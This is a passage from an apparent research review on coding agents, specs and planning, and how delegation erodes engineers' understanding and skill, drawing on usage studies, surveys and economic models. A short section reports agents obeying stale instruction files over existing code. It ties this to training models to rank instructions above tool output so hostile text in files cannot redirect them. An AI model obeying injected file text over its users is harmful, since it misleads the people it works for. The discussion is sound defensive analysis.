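Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a spec and its code can come to differ. Suppose the spec for the password reset requires links to expire after one hour. It is implementation drift if the agent builds links that last two hours, and spec decay if the team later chooses two hours but changes only the code. A test can reveal the mismatch in either case, but only someone who knows what the team decided can tell whether to correct the code or the spec.

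In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of the spec files have a single recorded commit, but this figure exaggerates how often people abandon specs after writing them. OpenSpec, the tool behind most of the files, moves the spec for every completed change into an archive, and the recorded histories do not follow a file to a new location. Nobody needs to update the archived files. OpenSpec users also keep a second kind of spec that describes how each part of the system should behave now. Of these, 47% have one commit and 30% have three or more, so some teams do maintain them. A spec with only one commit may also still be accurate, since the behaviour it describes may never have changed.

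The contents of specs give a stronger reason to expect decay. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model label a sample of 1,000 specs and estimated that 77.6% of specs overall contain implementation detail. Three-quarters of those name items such as functions, file paths or library versions, which engineers often change without changing what the software does. An estimated 82% of specs describe new features. Many practitioners skip the spec process for bugs and small changes, and one said there was no time for it during an urgent repair, so specs are likely to miss the hurried fixes that a later engineer would most want explained.

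Keeping every old spec solves only part of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues report that most archived change records are written by agents and describe what changed without explaining why. An engineer reading such an archive could learn that the online shop once stopped queueing excess requests, but not that it did so because the queue had created duplicate orders.

Outdated documents can also mislead agents. The evidence comes from instruction files, which tell an agent how to build a project and which conventions to follow. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) treats outdated instructions, such as commands that no longer work, as a form of documentation debt. In the tests in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents usually followed an outdated file when it conflicted with the existing code. Claude Code typically followed the file but mentioned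 the conflict in its final reply. The paper's explanation is that the harness gives the model the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. AI developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that hostile text in a file can't redirect them. An agent that opens a spec as an ordinary file might therefore give it less weight.

Telling the agents, in one added sentence, that existing code takes precedence over documentation largely fixed the problem. Across 40 projects, the two agents then followed the code in nine out of ten choices. This rule is sensible for coding conventions but risky for specs. If an agent forgot to exempt payment confirmations from the shop's rate limiter, the next agent to follow the rule would treat the mistake as the intended design, even though line 4 of the spec forbids it.

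## How working developers share planning with agents, and what they report losing

A repository shows who saved a spec but seldom shows who did the thinking behind it. Transcripts of sessions with an agent show more, because they include the user's instructions, questions and objections. Most of these transcripts belong to the companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

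### Who makes the decisions in a session

Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each session, label each as planning or execution, and credit it to the user or to Claude.

| Kind of decision | What it covers | User's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to do, which approach to take, what counts as done | About 70% |
| Execution | Which files to change, what code to write and in what language, which commands to run | About 20% |

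By these figures, people who work interactively with Claude Code still do most of their own planning. But Anthropic's definitions count some design choices as execution, including the choice of programming language, which affects everyone who later maintains the software. They also count the choice of files, so deciding to put the password reset's request limit in the shared login code could count as execution. More than half of the plan files that researchers found on GitHub list files and locations, so a user who made every "planning" decision could still have left the agent to decide much of what a written plan usually contains.

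It is also hard to say who made a decision when the agent proposed it and the user agreed. If Claude drafts eight steps and the user accepts them with a keypress, the model could reasonably credit either. Crediting the user makes careless approval look the same as careful planning. The model may also miss decisions that nobody discussed, such as what the shop's rate limiter does when its store fails, and leaving these out would make the user's share look larger than it was.

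The 70% is an average across many kinds of work, not a figure for engineers changing software. Only 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. In the rest, people deployed software, explored a codebase, planned a change, analysed data or wrote documents. Individual sessions also varied widely. Claude took about eight actions after each prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so people who delegated the planning also let Claude work for longer between prompts.

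Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. In such use, a script or an automated pipeline typically starts the agent, and nobody replies while it works. Whoever wrote the script may have planned the job carefully, but they aren't there to object to the agent's approach. People therefore probably make a smaller share of the planning decisions across all Claude Code use than in the interactive sessions Anthropic studied.

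Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that users stay in charge, and outsiders can't easily check its reading of private transcripts. When Anthropic compared some of the model's labels with automatic records, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is good evidence that the model can recognise coding, but not that it can identify who made a decision. Anthropic acknowledges that its labels are hard to validate, partly because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

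### Expertise and successful sessions

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed in Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

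Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These comparisons account for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

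Some of the relationship between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured it. A user who asks for thorough tests looks more expert, and when those tests pass, they count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which lowers the expertise rating. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the results are weaker evidence that expertise causes success than if users had taken a separate test of expertise beforehand.

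Experience in software work mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits the view that knowing what software should do matters more than knowing how to write it. But the measure covers only the session, and a commit with passing tests doesn't show that its author understands the code. The graduate student who passed every test with Copilot's first answer but understood little of the code might well have counted as a success by this measure.

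### Writing the plan or drafting it together

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each. Eleven worked on new features and controlled the design. Eight of these wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The other two developers spent the session debugging.

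Huang and colleagues found people playing a much larger role in planning than Agarwal and colleagues did in 2026, when nearly all of the 21 practitioners studied had agents draft their specs. Huang and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, and habits may have changed since then as models improved. The groups also differed, because people who adopt spec-driven development often choose tools that write the first draft. Developers may also plan more carefully than usual when a researcher is watching and has asked them to think aloud.

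Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, half of whom mentioned setting the requirements and design themselves, although they were not asked about control. The researchers deliberately looked for enthusiasts, recruiting from GitHub projects related to AI, yet many respondents still wanted to control the design. Only 6% of the people invited replied, and developers who had tried agents and given up were unlikely to take part.

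In the observed sessions, nine developers working within their own expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks set the requirements and watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, but did not always read the code. This is a sensible use of limited time because checking unfamiliar code is slow, but it means developers read less of the code on tasks where they had more to learn.

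Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and call drafting a plan with an agent "co-planning". One developer asked the agent why it had proposed two classes (units of code) and why it had arranged the folders as it had. Another, unable to get the right plan from the agent, wrote the central piece of code and told the agent to build around it. A third left the agent to work alone, and it made an important technical decision in one part of the project, then a conflicting one hours later.

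These developers said they planned mainly to avoid reviewing and repairing code later, but they may also have learned about their systems along the way. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer said planning had given them a very clear understanding of the features, the architecture and the technical decisions. Another still coded the difficult architectural parts by hand, because doing so forced them to understand what the agent was building. Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most material about supervising agents, so the people in them probably think about supervision more than most developers do.

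A good plan can also give a developer false confidence. Several of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted the agent's plan during code review to describe accurately what the agent had done. Someone who reviews the password reset this way would miss an agent's change to the one-hour limit. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. This makes the interviewees' admissions of shortcuts more persuasive, though colleagues at one company may share habits that are less common elsewhere.

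### Which planning tasks developers want to keep

"Planning" covers several tasks, and developers are more protective of some than others. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. In this selection, the human and agent columns include people who wanted that side to do all or most of the task.

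| Task | Human | Both about equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the work must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Develop and criticise ideas in a spec or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Understand the domain or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Split the work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implement the change and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

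Most respondents wanted to set the goal and decide how to test whether the work was complete. They were more divided over who should develop the approach, and most were willing to let agents do much of the work of dividing the task into steps. This roughly matches the arrangement in which a person writes a short spec and an agent expands it. Only about half thought that people should do most of the work of understanding an unfamiliar codebase, although critics of delegation expect engineers to lose that kind of understanding.

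Respondents gave their preferences, and people don't always work the way they think they should. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents came from Germany. Even so, 69 people who did not regularly use coding agents ranked the tasks in much the same order, though they wanted people to do more of nearly every task.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 agent users how much independence they gave their agents. In planning, 34% of respondents gave agents high autonomy, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% in testing. Still, 13% let the agent plan with complete independence. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities only about 2%. The rest could reflect measurement error or individual preferences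 for particular tasks. Two people on the same team may therefore share planning with their agents in very different ways, which an average across developers would hide.

Respondents also reported intervening when the agent misunderstood the task (65%) or chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Many developers who let an agent propose the design therefore still judge it to some extent, but they can reject a bad choice only if they notice it and know enough to recognise that it is bad.

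### Working without an agent

Many developers respond to this problem by doing some of the work themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The survey combined these reasons in one answer, so the figure doesn't show how many people were protecting their understanding of a system and how many were maintaining their general skill. The most common reason for working without an agent, given by 59%, was that it was faster or easier.

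Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led a discussion among 22 people at a software design conference in July 2026, which they describe in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). Some participants avoided AI for certain tasks because they enjoyed the work and feared losing the skill. Others saw no reason to do tasks an AI could do for them, and the group did not resolve the disagreement.

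None of these studies tested whether occasional practice is enough. Volz's flight-planning experiment suggests that it may not be, at least for beginners. Professionals who choose their own practice may also keep the tasks they enjoy and delegate the unpleasant debugging they would need to do in an outage. One respondent to Ververs and colleagues wanted to be able to work alone sometimes without colleagues judging them for being slower.

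### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's engineers started using coding agents unusually early and have used them heavily. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The report describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude well, but may lose those skills by using Claude too much. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who have to take over a failing plant. Anthropic's version applies even when nothing has visibly failed, because engineers need skill to notice a bad decision.

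One engineer described Claude proposing a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, the kind a very talented junior engineer might suggest. The engineer recognised the problem from experience. Someone who had only ever approved plans might have missed it, even after reading this one carefully.

Interviewees reported understanding their codebases less, failing to form new skills, and losing skills they already had. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but that this reading builds a picture of the system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so this learning happens less often. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI, and so never gains the expertise. A third was sure that their existing engineering skills were fading, although nobody tested them.

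Interviewees consistently said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves. The learning they described losing had come largely from debugging and exploring, so they could lose it while still doing the planning. This suggests that writing the plan isn't enough to protect engineers' understanding, and that they also learn from what happens when somebody carries it out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who worried most may not have been the ones who kept the most design work. Habits were also changing, with code design or planning rising from 1% to 10% of the company's internal Claude Code transcripts between February and August 2025.

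Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for respondents' names, and Anthropic warns that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Engineers have less reason to exaggerate when they tell their employer that its product is making them rusty, so these reports deserve some weight. But concern about human oversight is also a respectable opinion at a company that presents itself as cautious about AI. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

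### Approving what one doesn't understand

van Heesch and colleagues suggest three ways in which architects, the engineers responsible for a system's overall design, could gradually lose track of it. They may accept a plausible decision without understanding the reasons for it. They may understand it at the time but think about it too briefly to remember it. Or they may receive so many requests for approval that they agree automatically, as people do with cookie notices on websites. The researchers call this last habit "fly-by approval".

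They developed this explanation from the discussion and did not observe anybody approving plans. Something like the first problem was common in Wu and colleagues' survey, where half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to handle interruptions, or to monitor agents while doing something else, were slightly more likely to agree (correlations of 0.22 and 0.24), but the survey can't show whether these demands caused them to approve such code.

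Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily check other things the agents do as carefully. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages are for approving actions, so they don't directly apply to plans. Still, a company shouldn't assume that engineers who review code thoroughly also read plans thoroughly.

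A participant in the focus group said that an architect who accepts an AI's working solution without researching the problem may never see most of the alternatives. This can happen even when an engineer understands the plan. For the password reset, an engineer might learn exactly how the agent's random tokens work and never discover that signed tokens were an option. This doesn't matter until the company wants something the current design handles badly. In Naur's terms, the engineer can explain what the program does but may be worse at changing it.

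The group partly agreed that programming skills are in more danger than architectural thinking, because architecture has always consisted of decisions and trade-offs. Boeing 747 pilots, however, had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with handling the aircraft, which suggests the opposite. Architectural thinking may be safe while architects still make the decisions, but the comparison with pilots is more worrying if an agent makes most of them. Of the 18 participants who completed a questionnaire, 12 were academics and five used AI only occasionally, so many of them had probably delegated few architectural decisions.

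### Engineers who report learning more, or losing nothing

Other engineers report gaining skills or losing only minor ones. Several focus group participants thought working with AI had made them better at writing specifications, because an imprecise one quickly produced the wrong result. An engineer at Anthropic said that using AI still required careful thought, and that testing ideas quickly had sped up learning in some areas. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well.

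Agents can also help people understand code. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used agents to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies. One respondent to Ververs and colleagues often has an agent propose or build a prototype, then asks questions until they understand how it works. This resembles how the two people with the highest scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked. But it takes time, and the developer has to be curious about a program that already runs.

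Some reports of new abilities are harder to interpret. Engineers at Anthropic who normally work on databases or servers had begun to build user interfaces. One produced an interface that impressed the company's designers, and told them Claude had made it. This engineer could clearly do more with Claude, but may or may not have learned to design interfaces. A test without Claude would settle this, but Anthropic did not give one.

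A few engineers accept the loss. The engineer who was sure their skills were fading no longer needed them and expected to be able to recover them if necessary. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will go back to how it was before AI. This position is reasonable for skills that agents will reliably supply, but it doesn't resolve the paradox of supervision, because engineers need some of these skills now to check an agent's work.

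Self-reports are more reliable for some of these losses than for others. Students in the web game experiment judged their understanding of their code fairly well, so engineers who say they barely know a codebase are probably right. People seem to judge faded skills less accurately, as Gillen's overconfident pilots did. An engineer who has not designed a data model unaided for a year may sincerely but wrongly report no loss, while one who feels rusty may recover after a day's practice. Engineers also cannot report missing a decision they never knew about.

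Worry about relying on AI doesn't measure lost skill either. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 58% of agent users were concerned about relying too much on AI tools. Heavier users were no more concerned than others, although they trusted the tools more. If heavy use had steadily damaged their skills in ways they noticed, one might expect them to worry more. But people who worry about dependence may also limit their use, which would hide such a pattern.

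### Looking for the author during an outage

In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache described a situation in which lost understanding would matter immediately. He played an engineer responsible for keeping a website running and asked the host to play a developer. In the scenario, production is down, and Kalache uses the command git blame to find out who last changed the broken code. In the past, he would have asked that person to sit beside him and help. Now the command still identifies the developer, but they may have prompted an AI to write the code and not know what it does.

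An essay on LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, makes the same point in terms of accountability. Software teams have relied on a chain of people who wrote the code, reviewed it and put their names on it. With coding agents, a name on a commit is no longer good evidence that someone can explain the code.

Kalache's scene is an illustration, not a report of an actual outage. In his conference talk *From Vibes to Outages* (2025), he also linked AI-assisted coding to higher incident rates and to developers knowing their own code less well. He works for Rootly, which sells incident-management software, so he hears about many outages but also benefits when companies worry about them. He may also overstate how well developers knew their code in the past, since they forget code they wrote by hand too. A company could test his claim with its own incident records by comparing how long engineers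 took to diagnose faults in changes they planned themselves and in changes of similar size and age that an agent planned.

In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports that an engineer told him features he had generated with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The engineer knew he should review the agent's code carefully, but he found it hard to understand code he hadn't written and easy to skip the review under pressure to work faster. He was describing poor supervision more than fading skill, and a slower pace might have prevented both crashes. Newport doesn't name the engineer, and we can't tell whether he would have shipped other faults under the same pressure without AI.

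Accounts like these reach the public because they are striking. An engineer who approved a plan, understood it and fixed a small bug six months later has little to write about. Vendors also have good reason to publicise users who became more productive. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) focuses on what practitioners say about the loss of understanding. Such material can show which problems people describe, but not how many developers have them, even if hundreds of accounts agree. Writers also read one another, and a shared phrase such as "cognitive debt" can help them recognise a vague discomfort but also lead them to describe different problems as if they were the same.

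Team knowledge is especially hard to judge from personal accounts, because no individual sees all of it. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes a programmer named Armin, who observes that agents let a team keep making progress where people would once have had to talk to each other. He doesn't say whether this is good or bad. At Anthropic, one employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, though about half of the employees interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together. A senior engineer there was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. If so, the juniors may be gaining skill while senior engineers hear less about what the juniors are building.

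## What it costs a firm when engineers understand less

A company whose junior engineers learn from an agent instead of from senior colleagues benefits now but may lose out later. Economists have begun to model this kind of trade-off by treating skill as an asset that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse. A firm that delegates more work to AI gets more output today but reduces its stock of skill. Understanding of a codebase grows and fades in much the same way, although its loss affects different people.

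### A break-even calculation for one small program

In the bug-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce one with a chat model, a saving of 610 seconds. Later, they took 2 minutes 3 seconds to inspect the hand-written program and 2 minutes 33 seconds to inspect the prompted one. If every later inspection takes 30 seconds longer, the extra time cancels the saving after about 20 inspections. Engineers will rarely inspect such a small program that often, so on time alone prompting is clearly better.

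Participants found an average of 80% of the four planted bugs in prompted code and 88.5% in hand-written code, so they missed 0.34 more bugs per inspection of prompted code. If each missed bug later takes somebody half an hour, the extra misses add about 612 seconds per inspection, which cancels out the time saved after about one inspection.

| Assumed cost of a missed bug | Inspections until the saving is gone, with four bugs each time | With one bug each time |
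|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| 4 hours | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The half hour is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A missed bug might take a minute to correct, or it might cause an outage. Oertel and colleagues did not test separately whether the difference in bugs found could be due to chance. Engineers who inspect the same program several times will get to know it, so the gap should shrink with each inspection.

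The calculation compares coding by hand with prompting, not two ways of planning, so a firm can't use it to decide whether its engineers should do their own planning. But it suggests that a firm making that decision should worry more about what engineers overlook in unfamiliar code than about how long they take to read it.

### How skill changes in the augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a longer period, in which AI use gradually changes what a worker can do. Somebody decides what share of the work to hand to AI. The worker's skill is S, on a scale where 1 is the most this person could reach with constant practice, and the share handed over is u. Output at any moment is

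output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work the person does alone, which depends only on their skill. The second is the work done with AI. It includes a contribution that is the same whoever uses the tool (α) and one that grows with the user's skill (β). For example, α is high when an agent writes a standard password reset, and β is high when the quality of an agent's plan depends heavily on the engineer's objections to it. The last part, γ, reduces the benefit of each further piece of work handed over, since people delegate the most suitable tasks first.

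Skill follows a second equation:

yearly change in skill = κ[(1 − u) − S]

In Caosun and Aral's model, a person's skill moves towards a target equal to the share of work they still do unaided, at a speed set by κ. Someone who hands over a quarter of their work drifts towards 75% of their potential. If they stop using AI, they recover, regaining half the loss in about 2.3 years at the speed used in the main example (κ = 0.3).

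The person who decides on AI use has to weigh output now against output later. In the example, where α is 0.8 and β is 1.3, a worker planning a ten-year career would hand over 14% of the work in the long run, and their skill would settle at 0.86. A manager who expects to stay three years would have the worker hand over 26%, and skill would settle at 0.75. The manager's choice is reasonable over three years, because most of the extra output arrives in that time and most of the loss arrives afterwards.

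With γ set at 1, the equations also give the worker's output under the manager's choice, starting from full skill.

| Time since adopting AI | Skill | Output (1 = before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 years | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.95 |

When the manager leaves after three years, the worker still produces 5% more than before AI. Output falls below its pre-AI level nearly two years later, under a new manager. Even when the worker chooses, output ends up about 1% below the starting point in the long run. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss, and a well-informed person can reasonably accept it because they value the early gains more than the later shortfall.

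### When the worker ends up worse off

The trap is a stricter condition than steady-state loss. A worker is in the trap if their whole future from the day of adoption is worse, by their own standards, than it would have been without AI. Workers who choose their own AI use and care only about output at work can't fall into it, because they could always have chosen not to use AI.

Caosun and Aral identify two causes of the trap. One is that the manager has a sufficiently shorter time horizon than the worker. The other is that the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker outside the job. An engineer may value being able to change employers, work on side projects or understand things without help, none of which appears in the firm's accounts.

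In the example, letting a manager with a short horizon set the pace is not quite enough to cause the trap. If the worker discounts the future by 10% a year, the early gains outweigh the later losses by less than 1% of the total. But if the worker also privately values their skill at even 4% of what they produced before AI, they would have been better off without AI.

An engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to resist a manager's pressure to delegate planning to AI than one in a company town, because skill is worth more to an engineer who can take it to another employer. Engineers may also choose to delegate more than is good for them or the company if promotion depends on this quarter's output.

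Caosun and Aral recommend work arrangements in which the result depends more on the worker's judgement. Lawyers might draft their own analysis before seeing the AI's version, and engineers could do the same with a plan. However, their skill equation depends only on how much work people delegate. Under that equation, an engineer who questions every step of an agent's plan loses skill at the same rate as one who approves it with a keypress, if both delegate the same share. The experiments on students who explained or reviewed AI code suggest that how people engage with the AI's work does matter, at least for understanding that code. The equation therefore probably overstates the skill engineers lose when they review plans carefully.

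### Beginners and experts with the same tool

When the AI's usefulness depends little on the user's skill (β below 1 in the model), the least skilled people gain the most from AI, so they use it most and practise least. As their skill falls, they have even more reason to use it. Skilled people use it less and keep improving.

If this feedback is strong enough, the two groups separate permanently. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker who starts below a third of their potential ends up with no skill, while one who starts above that level eventually reaches full potential. The threshold is higher under a manager with a shorter time horizon, so the same junior engineer might become an expert under one manager but not under another.

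The complete loss of skill results from simplified equations and shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But an agent that does little harm to a veteran could prevent a beginner from ever learning to design a data model, so a firm may want to delay juniors' access to some of the agent's help, even if it gives seniors all of it.

### What the model leaves out

Caosun and Aral assume that AI cannot build the skill in question. But they acknowledge that a programmer who delegates routine coding might get better at system design, and that the gain could outweigh the loss. Earlier tools give some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. However, students with calculators still had to decide which calculation to do, whereas an engineer can delegate that kind of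 decision to an agent.

It is also unclear how much practice AI displaces, and of what kind. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) felt that when they programmed with AI, they had less control over design and architecture, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and talked through problems with colleagues less. They also felt they broke problems into smaller parts somewhat less often, but they reported almost no change in how much they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. If their impressions are right, engineers are losing more practice at planning and discussing problems than at fixing bugs, a difference that a single measure of skill would not show.

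Recovery may be harder than the skill equation implies. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems and assumes that it is harder to rebuild once little of it remains. A team that has lost its mentors and diagnostic habits gets less from each hour of practice. In the model, once the ability falls below some threshold, it keeps shrinking even after people stop using AI, and only deliberate retraining brings it back. With Battu's illustrative numbers, that threshold is about 5% of the maximum, so a team would have to lose nearly all of its ability first. Battu also allows for AI that encourages exploration, for example by suggesting several competing explanations of a fault, and in that case more AI use builds the ability.

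None of these papers measures how fast engineers lose skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar feedback in general reasoning ability and states that irreversible decline from AI is still a hypothesis. The models can show what would follow if skill fades at a given rate, but they are not evidence that it does.

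### From one worker to a whole staff

A firm can replace a worker whose skill has faded, as long as someone is still training skilled workers. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu 2026, revised October) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors. It divides the firm's tasks into those almost anyone can do decently with AI and those that still need a senior's judgement. Juniors used to start on the first kind and work their way up. Now the AI does that work, and practice on it no longer teaches juniors what a senior needs to know.

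In the model, the supply of new seniors depends on the product of three quantities, all of which can fall at once: the number of juniors, the share of their work they do unaided, and the share of the firm's tasks that AI doesn't cover. In Catrinescu's main scenario, this product falls to 36% of its 2022 level by 2035. Almost all of the fall comes from delegation. If juniors did all their work unaided, the product would be at 98%.

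The costs arrive long after the savings. For a team that had ten seniors and about fourteen juniors in 2022, the model gives these results for 2035:

| | Main scenario, 2035 |
|---|---|
| Annual saving on wages | €367,000 (21%) |
| Work that nobody can do properly | 1.5% of all tasks, worth about €26,000 a year |
| Senior capacity for work that AI doesn't cover | Down 41% |
| Time to train an average junior into a senior | 9.0 years, up from 4.9 |

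Only the first two rows would show up in a budget, and together they look excellent. But the firm runs short of senior engineers in 2032, and by 2050 it can't do 9% of its work properly.

The remedy in the model is to give juniors some of the hardest work and have them do it without AI. If they take a fifth of the tasks that AI doesn't cover, the supply of new seniors rises from 36% to 59% of its old level. The firm loses about 4% of its output each year to their extra mistakes. In 2035, it loses more work than a firm that doesn't train juniors this way (4.1% against 1.5%). By 2050, when few of today's managers will still be in their jobs, it loses less (4.7% against 9.1%).

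Catrinescu also distinguishes between knowledge that an AI company can learn from everyone's code and knowledge that belongs to one firm. Future agents will know to hash a password-reset token, for example, but no vendor can tell the online shop why it rejected a queue for its rate limiter. In a test of the model, a quarter of the firm's work suddenly becomes unfamiliar in 2040, perhaps because of a new regulation. The vendor's AI gradually relearns the shared knowledge, but in the main scenario the firm's own knowledge doesn't recover, and by 2052 the firm can't properly do 16% of its work.

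These dates and percentages depend on the model's inputs, many of which are guesses. Catrinescu had no measurements of how quickly AI takes over senior work or how much of a firm's knowledge is specific to that firm. The model also holds wages and demand for the firm's product fixed. If cheaper software led customers to want much more of it, the firm might keep more people at both levels. The model is not specific to software, and it assumes seniors' skill stays constant, so it leaves out the loss of skill that concerned Caosun and Aral.

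The most important objection to the model, which Catrinescu accepts as unresolved, is that it leaves out what juniors learn while using AI. A junior who approves an agent's plan for the rate limiter, is on call when it fails and has to work out why may learn a good deal about both agents and rate limiters. But the junior has to deal with the failure to learn this, and if a senior approved the plan and gets the call, the senior learns it instead.

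### If agents rarely need help

There is a strong economic case for letting engineers lose some of this understanding. An engineer's understanding of a system is useful mainly when the agent gets something wrong or can't continue. If agents become more reliable, engineers will step in less often, and a firm will gain less from spending thousands of hours keeping everyone's understanding current.

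Agents are improving quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already noted that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, too short to test models that were advancing so fast.

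A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so an engineer cannot hand over three days of work without checking the result. The horizon for 80% reliability is shorter. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with answers that researchers can check. A choice between two sound designs for a password reset often has no such answer and depends on what the company wants.

Even so, the trend favours delegation, and Caosun and Aral's equations show how that trend could remove the problem they describe. Take a worker who sets their own AI use, plans ten years ahead and has a tool with β equal to 1. Using the tool is worthwhile once α passes 0.75, but it leaves long-run output lower than before AI until α passes 1.25, and higher after that. A firm that adopts agents while α is between those values may be past 1.25 a year or two later, with engineers who are less skilled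 but output that is higher. If the tool alone becomes better than a fully skilled person, the firm loses no output by letting the skill disappear.

Whether understanding loses its value as agents improve also depends on how much time it saves on the failures that remain. Suppose a team has to step in 100 times a year, and an engineer who understands the system saves one hour each time compared with one who doesn't. Understanding then saves 100 hours a year. If better agents cut the number of interventions to ten, and understanding saves five hours on each of these harder cases, it saves 50 hours a year. If it saves 20 hours on each, the total is 200, twice as much as before.

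The remaining cases are likely to be expensive. A capable agent will already have fixed the mistakes that tests and error messages can reveal, so those left will look like correct behaviour, such as a missing exemption for payment confirmations. In Anthropic's usage logs, experts rescued troubled sessions far more often than novices did, which suggests that expertise still helps when an agent is stuck. Engineers who rarely step in get little practice, so each rescue may take them longer, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

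But understanding the system doesn't always help with harder cases. Some may be so difficult that an engineer who understands the system can do no more than one who doesn't, and both have to wait for a better model. A second agent might solve others, especially if it can read the whole codebase in minutes and the team has recorded the reasons for its decisions. Understanding is then worth little, however serious the failure. The most valuable knowledge is what agents can't get from the code, so better agents may reduce the value of knowing how the token table works much faster than the value of knowing why the shop rejected a queue.

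A firm could also prepare for rare failures by paying a few engineers to know the critical systems deeply and letting the rest rely on agents. This costs less than keeping every engineer in practice, but the team can lose critical knowledge when one of those few leaves. It also works only if the firm can find replacements, which again raises Catrinescu's question of where new senior engineers will come from.

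### Who pays for the loss

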